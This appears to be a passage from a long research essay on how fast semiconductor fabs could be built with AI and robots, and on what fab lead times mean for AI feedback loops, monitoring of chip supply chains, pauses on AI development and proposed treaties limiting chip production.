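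Lee's thought experiment is harsher than what would probably happen, because the experts would still be there. Fabs already record hundreds of signals from each tool and keep technicians' repair notes. If workers wore cameras while AI directed them, the AI could also learn from what they did with their hands. Cotra's first reply is therefore convincing for jobs that people are still doing when the training starts, but weaker for small suppliers that have little reason to record their methods or good reason to keep them secret.

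Cotra and Lee also disagree about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoids are not useful yet mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their hands are far less capable than human ones and that they break down too often. If each robot needed two days of repair by another robot for every seven days it worked, repairs would take up 29% of all robot labour. With one such repair a year, the share would be under 1%.

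They largely agree that AI could direct people long before it could replace them. Lee thinks AI could do this a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of the work in many jobs, and people to do the rest.

If robots did 95% of the 33 million hours of work in a typical fab project, people would have to do about 1.65 million. A crew of 8,000 could finish that in five or six weeks if no task had to wait for another. Partial automation could therefore make fab construction much faster even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is many decades away.

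### Nanotechnology

Forethought describes a later stage in which tiny machines build things, including copies of themselves. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days, so such machines might multiply far faster than factories. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might become self-sufficient by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines. Lee thinks a new technology of this kind could take decades to develop.

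If these machines could make computing hardware directly, they would replace fabs and would not need wafers or EUV scanners. Nobody has built anything close to this, and the time it takes to build a conventional fab is no guide to when someone might. A forecast that relies on nanotechnology therefore needs a separate assumption about when such machines could be built.

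## Why chip engineers and takeoff modellers disagree

Takeoff modellers, who forecast AI-driven growth, expect an automated economy to double its machinery in about a year. Most chip engineers expect fabs to keep taking years to build. The two groups partly disagree about how chipmaking works, but they also assume different kinds of AI, measure different things and forecast over different periods, so their figures conflict less than they seem to.

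### The engineer's case

The most detailed sceptical argument comes from the yield engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the US. The engineer imagines that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow. The engineer estimates that leading-edge capacity would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%, even if capable humanoid robots arrived too. After three years, the industry would have only 8–11% more capacity than without AI.

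The forecast rests on four limits:

- **Tools.** ASML's suppliers need time to expand, and AI cannot greatly speed up the grinding of optics or the assembly and testing of scanners.
- **Trial wafers.** However fast AI analysed defects, engineers would still have to run wafers to get the data. Raising the yield of a leading-edge process has usually taken one to two years. If no sensor records the cause of a fault, better analysis will not find it.
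- **Construction.** Better scheduling would save three to six months. Crews would still lose time to bad weather and have to finish the structure before installing tools.
- **Fixed waits.** Concrete has to harden, and some faults in equipment appear only after weeks or months of running.

The engineer expects robots to raise output only slightly, perhaps by less than 1%, because they would mostly replace maintenance technicians. Robots would also need months of testing, since a robot that fitted the wrong one of two similar seals could cause enormous losses. These arguments are convincing for a fab that is already running, but the engineer barely considers robots that build new fabs and tools.

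The bottlenecks are real, but the engineer did not calculate the growth figures from them. The engineer is 70–80% confident in the bottleneck analysis but calls the 20–30% increase in the growth rate a guess. The forecast for all chips has the same increase, from 7% a year to 8.4–9.1%, which is suspicious because older chips do not need EUV scanners and should be easier to scale up.

Two of the engineer's inputs are also unreliable. The engineer sometimes gives ASML's yearly output of 65 EUV scanners as a quarterly figure, and also cites an estimate that lead times grow by a year for every tenfold increase in compute. That estimate appears to come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which is about projects to build new AI models, not fabs.

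The engineer lists five findings that would justify a higher forecast.

| Finding | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Simulations predict yield without trial wafers | Useful results for single steps, none for a complete leading-edge process |
| ASML goes from 65 to more than 200 EUV scanners a year within two years | ASML plans about 85 for 2027 and is studying 110 for 2028 |
| Concrete reaches full strength in hours | Some mixes reach a typical 28-day strength within 24 hours |
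| A new way of printing replaces EUV and scales up quickly | Several in development, none making leading-edge chips in volume |
| Automation has removed the need for physical trials in another complex industry | Partial examples, such as nuclear weapons |

Faster concrete would barely shorten the schedule, so the nuclear example is more relevant. After the US stopped explosive tests in 1992, it kept its weapons in service for three decades using simulations and smaller experiments. But it had data from more than 1,000 earlier tests and was mostly maintaining existing designs, which is closer to copying a chip process than to inventing one.

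### Other people who know the industry

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They get this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, including a 46% chance that the world builds enough chip and power capacity. Sanders researched semiconductor physics and advised chip companies before joining OpenAI.

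They point out that larger orders take longer to deliver. A cloud company can supply ten AI chips in seconds, but 100,000 might take months or years because Nvidia has to secure more capacity at TSMC. Ten million would require new fabs, which they assume take three to five years to build. A billion would also require more toolmakers, power plants and trained engineers. Much of that expansion could happen in parallel, but not where one tool is needed to build the next.

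Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave even odds that AI could get two million wafers a year by about 2038 if it needed them. That was 100 times their estimate of Nvidia's use in early 2023. By the rough estimate given earlier, AI is already using about 1.5 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the newer figure covers every AI chip designer, but their odds now look too low. Their assumption about build times has held up well, but AI got many of those wafers by taking a larger share of existing production.

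They also doubt that early AGI would remove the physical limits. They argue that it would probably arrive late in the period and would not immediately solve logistical problems that thousands of capable people have worked on for decades. This is a good argument about a 2043 deadline, but it is weaker against forecasts that begin only once capable AI and robots are widely available.

TSMC's C.C. Wei is the most prominent sceptic about building fabs quickly. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reports that in June 2026 he wished Musk "good luck" with Terafab and said it would take a long time. But Wei evidently thinks fabs can be built somewhat faster, because on the April call where he said there were "no shortcuts", he also said TSMC was working with builders and toolmakers to bring its own schedule forward.

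Elon Musk disagrees with chipmakers about how quickly a new fab can start production. According to Wccftech, he said they told him it would take five years, when he wanted chips in one or two. Fortune (2026) notes that he has no background in chip production and a history of over-promising.

Sceptics also disagree among themselves about labour. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are not a serious limit, because entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks. Negele and colleagues consider skilled people the main limit, a view that favours the modellers, but they still find a significant expansion plausible.

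A contest essay, *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective*, argues that ideas do not limit progress in large-scale industry the way they might limit basic research. The chip industry has used its own improved hardware for decades and has outgrown the world economy, but its growth has not become explosive. This is a reason to doubt that AI limited to cognitive work would cause explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence about full automation, because the industry relied on human labour throughout.

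### The modellers' replies

Modellers can answer that today's build times reflect today's workers and incentives. Damon Binder, commenting as djbinder, distinguishes growth with existing equipment from growth with equipment chosen to expand quickly. The Samsung engineer forecasts the first kind, and Binder's main result describes the second. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is complete. He concedes that growth could slow sharply if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain.

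Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the chip shortage of 2020–2023 as evidence that incentives are not enough to expand chip production quickly. The shortage cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone, yet chipmakers could not meet demand in under three years. But much of that revenue would have gone to carmakers rather than chipmakers, who had reason to fear that demand would fall before new fabs opened. Chipmakers also had no large supply of extra skilled labour, so the shortage did not test what robots could do.

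Another reply is that a minimum time for one step is not a minimum for the whole project. This is true of most of the engineer's fixed waits, which can overlap with other work, but not of learning cycles.

The engineer's strongest reply is that a leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build, so most fabs started after the AI arrives would not open within the two-to-three-year horizon. Denain and Rivière likewise argue that robot production cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open.

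Suppose one forecast has capacity growing by 17.5% a year, while another has it growing by 14% a year for three years and then doubling every two years. Capacity in the second forecast is about 9% lower after three years but more than three times as high after ten. It would therefore be hard to tell from the first three years of growth which forecast was right, although the second also assumes that toolmakers expand during that time.

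### How much of the dispute is about different questions

| Forecast | AI assumed | What it measures | Horizon | Physical technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer | All digital work at ten times human speed, with or without humanoids | Growth in leading-edge capacity | 2–3 years | Today's |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that still falls short of doing nearly all work cheaply | Chance of making enough wafers | About 15 years | Much better chips from conventional fabs |
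| Wei | Today's | Lead time of one fab | Now | Today's |
| Binder's main calculation | Full automation | Growth of the whole economy | After industry has reorganised | Today's |
| Forethought | Full automation | Doubling time of robots and machinery | First and later doublings | Today's at first, then improving |

The compressed schedules described earlier show how much the assumptions about AI matter. As a crude rule, we can assume that capacity growth starts at the engineer's 14% and rises in inverse proportion to lead times.

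| Assumption | Decision to mature yield | Yearly growth by this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 59.5 months | 14% |
| AI does digital work | 48.5 months | 17% |
| AI directs human labour | 35 months | 24% |
| Full automation, today's technology | 17.6 months | 47% |
| The same, but tools arrive in month 24 | 33 months | 25% |

If AI does only digital work, the rule gives a figure within the engineer's range. Full automation gives 47%, which is much closer to the modellers' view, but this falls to 25% if tools arrive late. The rule leaves out how many fabs companies start at once, so these figures are not forecasts. They suggest, though, that most of the disagreement would disappear if both sides assumed the same AI and the same supply of tools.

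### Trials and tools

Two disagreements would remain. The first is how many physical trials superhuman AI would need to develop a process. In the compressed schedule for full automation with today's technology, needing 20 learning cycles instead of six would delay mature yield from month 18 to month 28.

The engineer doubts that AI could avoid many of these runs. Modellers can reply that AI would learn more from each one, as the single-step experiments suggest. A useful test would compare how many successive runs two similar fabs, one with AI engineers and one without, need to bring a complete process to the same yield.

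Chip engineers and takeoff modellers also disagree about how fast toolmakers and their suppliers could expand. *How critical is ASML to GPU progress* relays a senior chip architect's view that ASML has very little spare capacity. That explains why ASML's output cannot jump immediately, but not how fast it could grow if robots built more factories.

The answer probably differs from part to part, and an EUV scanner's mirrors are a harder problem than its structural frames. *Counting Atoms*, whose author knows machining, puts the work on the frames at 1,300 hours but argues that more machines, shifts and suppliers could handle it. If every scanner needs that much, 11 machines running 90% of the time could supply 65 scanners a year, and 33 could supply 200.

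To pass the engineer's test of making 200 scanners a year within two years, ASML would have to raise output by about 75% a year, rather than the 30% it plans. The engineer thinks success would show that manufacturing bottlenecks are mainly organisational. Success might instead show that robots can build and run many more mirror factories, even if each mirror still takes as long to make.

### What a good estimate would look like

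Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes a three-step method:

1. Define one technology precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies run, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long the AI would take, or what resources it would need.

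A fab suits this method well because, unlike most futuristic technologies, it already exists. A modeller could estimate the time from the decision to build until mature yield for a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month on an existing 3 nm process, assuming a million AI engineers working at ten times human speed and 100,000 robots with human dexterity. They would trace every tool and scarce part back to its maker and estimate how long each would take to produce. Repeating the calculation for a new process, slower suppliers or fewer robots would show which assumptions mattered most.

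Epoch AI suggests modelling AIs that merely match top human experts, so that nobody has to predict everything a superintelligence might invent. If these AIs could build the fab within a year, the same number of smarter AIs could too. If not, the calculation would at least show which further abilities would make a difference.

The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. He has not done a similar analysis for chips, and his data on the wider economy are too coarse to substitute for one.

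Chip engineers have better information than takeoff modellers but little reason to study what would happen if robot labour were nearly free. The Samsung engineer says much of the data needed for a better forecast is proprietary. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* recommends a panel of people with overlapping expertise for this kind of work. To study fabs, the panel would need figures that companies rarely publish, such as how long Zeiss takes to polish a mirror and how many trial runs TSMC needed for its last node.

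## What fab delays mean for AI feedback loops and compute governance

Nobody has yet made such an estimate, but we can work out what different lead times would mean for AI's growth and for governments that want to control it.

### Three feedback loops

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill describe three loops in which better AI leads to still better AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts both computing power and how efficiently software uses it.

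| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chipmaking methods | Many months to bring them into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more fabs, using robots | Years to build a fab | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy available on Earth |

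The authors call these numbers very rough. The odds apply only if AI has fully automated the loop and regulation and conflict do not interfere.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop is about as likely to accelerate as not. In hardware, each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many fabs, and any improvement in the robots would raise output further.

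Even if the production loop is the most likely of the three loops to accelerate eventually, a shortage of EUV mirrors could still hold it back for years.

Fab delays also slow part of the chip technology loop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that improvements to ASML's machines should take longer than months because they often require new fabs, and the authors agreed. New chip designs often avoid this delay.

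### Three years, one year or four months

Suppose AI takes over all AI research in month 0, and companies decide that day to have robots build enough fabs to double the output of AI chips. Existing fabs keep making chips at a steady rate, adding 125% of the original stock each year. This matches the 2.25-fold growth that AI 2027 forecasts, at least in the first year. The table leaves out wear and the time needed to package and install the chips.

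| Time from decision to volume output | New fabs open | Their chips make up a fifth of all AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Month 36 | Month 51 |
| 1 year | Month 12 | Month 19 |
| 4 months | Month 4 | Month 9 |

Whether these chips arrive too late to matter depends on how long a software-driven acceleration would last. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a baseline of 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The baseline comes from the AI Futures Project, whose median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. The 18-month figure assumes fast growth in compute, so the same progress on today's chips alone would take longer.

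Fabs that take three years to build would open 18 months after such an acceleration ended. One-year fabs would open six months before the end, which could still matter because in Gan's model the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Four-month fabs would supply chips for most of the period.

All these dates assume that the robots already exist. If making enough of them took 20 months, as guessed earlier, even fabs that take four months to build would not open until month 24.

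Slow fabs therefore do not prevent a fast takeoff driven by software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research capability would grow ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if compute stopped growing and software improved somewhat more slowly. It considers a 10,000-fold increase enough to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. However, the estimate extrapolates recent software trends, which arose while researchers had more and more chips for their experiments.

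Fab lead times matter much more if the software loop fizzles out, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, so their number doubles every two and a half years. By the same arithmetic, the doubling time would be 3.7 years if copying took three years, 15 months if it took one year, and five months if it took four months.

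Forethought also describes a scenario between these two, in which a rapid software explosion improves technology enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking. Today's build times would then be a poor guide to how long the next fabs would take to build.

The delay also affects who benefits. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever already owns the most AI chips, and most of those chips are in the US. Fast fab construction would give more power to countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

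### Fabs as a point of control

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or limiting AI chips and the means of making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) is an early full statement of the case for it. The chip supply chain is unusually easy to monitor because it depends on so few companies. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV scanners.

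Governments currently have a lot of leverage over this supply chain. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has become a binding constraint on AI.

Fabs are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, and the EUV scanners in one large fab draw about 20. They conclude that nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today. They also think governments could halt production altogether if they had to, though they assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty.

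Building a fab gives warning because people can see the project before it produces any chips. Suppose inspectors notice it six months after the decision to build. If the fab takes three years from that decision to reach volume output, they would have 30 months to act. If it takes one year, they would have six months. If it takes four months, the fab would already have been producing for two months.

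A government with access to ASML's order book could see new capacity coming before construction began, because chipmakers usually order EUV scanners a year or more before delivery. This early warning would be shorter if ASML delivered faster, and would disappear if small fabs could print fine patterns without EUV. Converting an existing fab is also harder to spot from outside than building a new one, because it needs little or no new construction.

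Past controls on tools have not always worked. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that Chinese companies, including a network of fabs linked to Huawei, were evading US sanctions. Those fabs were not secret, so the problem was enforcement rather than detection.

### If new fab starts stopped today

Chip output would keep growing after a halt on new projects, because fabs already under construction would still open. Suppose 20 fabs are producing AI chips when the halt begins, each fab takes three years to build, and the industry has been starting four a year, so 12 are under construction. Suppose also that the world has 20 units of chips installed at that point, where one unit is what a fab makes in a year.

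| Year after the halt | Fabs producing | Units installed at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 64 |
| 3 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | 32 | 124 |
| 5 | 32 | 156 |

Chip output rises by 60% by the time the last fab in the pipeline opens. The installed stock of chips grows almost eightfold in five years, because the fabs keep running after that. Even if 30% of chips wore out each year, as in *GATE*, the stock would more than quadruple.

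A halt on new fabs would work sooner if fabs were faster to build. If they took a year and the industry still started four a year, only four would be under construction when the halt began, and finishing them would raise output by 20%. If they took four months, output would rise by about 7%. But an industry that could build so quickly would probably start many more fabs each year. A country that broke the agreement could also catch up sooner.

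To limit compute within the first few years, governments would have to stop unfinished fab projects or cap what existing fabs produce, and neither step would remove the chips already in use.

### Chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that hold just 15%, though it searched only for large sites and used public sources.

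Inspectors with access to company records could do better. *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, that would leave about 300,000 unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that so few would escape. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. However, these smugglers faced export controls without the joint inspections that a treaty might bring.

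Better software makes hidden chips more dangerous. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, but a site with 3,700 would be well below that size.

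Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before controls on fabs do. As the compute needed for dangerous AI falls, a simpler and smaller fab could also become dangerous, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In response to the objection that countries would cheat, it proposes combining supplier audits, analysis of satellite images and power use, inspections and whistleblowers with a ban on risky AI research. If the ban worked, it would slow the software gains that make a small hidden stock of chips useful.

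### How growing compute weakens a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* models what happens if two countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first.

During the pause, either country could secretly restart. If the follower restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower that waited would have more compute and could catch up faster, so the leader would have less time to detect the breach and respond.

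Monitoring has to become more intensive as this window shrinks. If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is

1 − e^(−mw)

Gan chooses illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for an open race. A country that is caught falls back to the race. It has no reason to cheat if

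m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries per month. A country will therefore accept an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. The other condition requires *m* times the length of the window in months to be at least 0.383, so both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

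| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Do both countries gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile for both after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

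Gan does not model fabs, and instead assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, whatever the countries agree about chips. This is much faster than the 2.25-fold annual growth forecast in *AI 2027*. It is also faster than the AI Futures Project expects for most of its own plan, in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

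Slower growth would give the agreement much more time. If growth slowed to 2.25 times a year and Gan's other inputs stayed roughly the same, cooperation would remain worthwhile for about two and a half years. At 1.6 times a year, near the middle of the plan's later range, it would remain worthwhile for four or five years, compared with the plan's five-year pause.

A halt to new fabs could help even more by making a pause on AI research last longer. In Gan's baseline, cooperation fails once compute has grown about ninefold. In the pipeline example above, the installed stock would take nearly six years to grow that much. If 30% of chips wore out each year, the stock would level off at a little over five times its starting size and never reach that point. This result depends on Gan's invented payoffs.

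### Proposals to limit chip production

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers both existing fabs and new capacity. An international body would monitor AI chips from fabrication to installation and halt production at any plant it could not track. It could also cap total yearly output to stop countries from building up enough capacity for a rapid breakout. The cap would apply to fabs already under construction as well.

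*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that apply earlier, during fab construction and chip production. Governments could watch for new fab construction and restrict access to EUV machines and silicon wafers. Inspectors could check how many chips a fab makes and whether it makes only authorised designs. If a fab had to close, satellite images and electricity use could confirm that it had closed.

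*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to countries that had not met international safeguards. The paper also supports controls on inputs such as operating fabs, EUV machines and advanced optics.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and only two would cap production. The same two would also control exports of fab equipment.

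Export controls depend on countries staying in the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends inspecting fabs and documenting each transfer of chips and components, but says shared export controls would probably not survive if a member later left. A departing country would keep its fabs and tools, though it might still depend on others for spare parts and photoresist.

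Critics also question whether arms control suits AI at all. The American think tank NIPP (2026) says that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because countries are competing over industrial inputs such as compute, fabs and talent. Fabs are much easier to count than AI models, so the objection is weaker for a cap on fabs. But a country that limited its fabs might also lose chips for phones, cars and weapons. A cap on AI chips alone would avoid this, but MIRI acknowledges in its treaty that it is hard to tell from a chip's appearance what it can do.

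An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that every additional check by inspectors may expose strategically valuable information, while limits on what they can see leave doubts about compliance. This would be a serious problem in a leading-edge fab, where inspectors might learn process settings that took years to develop.

Even supporters of a pause disagree about whether to keep building fabs. The AI Futures Project would pause software progress and let compute grow, partly because simpler software on more chips may be easier to make safe. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the extra chips would make the situation much more dangerous if the deal to pause broke down. By its reading of the AI Futures Project's plan, compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion five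 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, one that began in 2033 would run 25 times as fast as without the deal, and one that began in 2040 would run about 600 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project answers that if one side cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. Forethought replies that the other side would have to destroy the cheater's fabs and robots too, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Forethought doubts that any government would carry out a threat to wipe out most of the physical economy.

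Forethought leans towards banning new compute and fab construction at first and improving AI slowly through software. It admits that software may be harder to make safe and is more likely to leak to secret projects. But governments could lift a ban on fabs later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy fabs already built. At today's pace, a government that lifted the ban would wait years for the first chips from a new fab. If robots could build a fab in months, that wait would be short, but governments would also have little warning if another country broke the ban.
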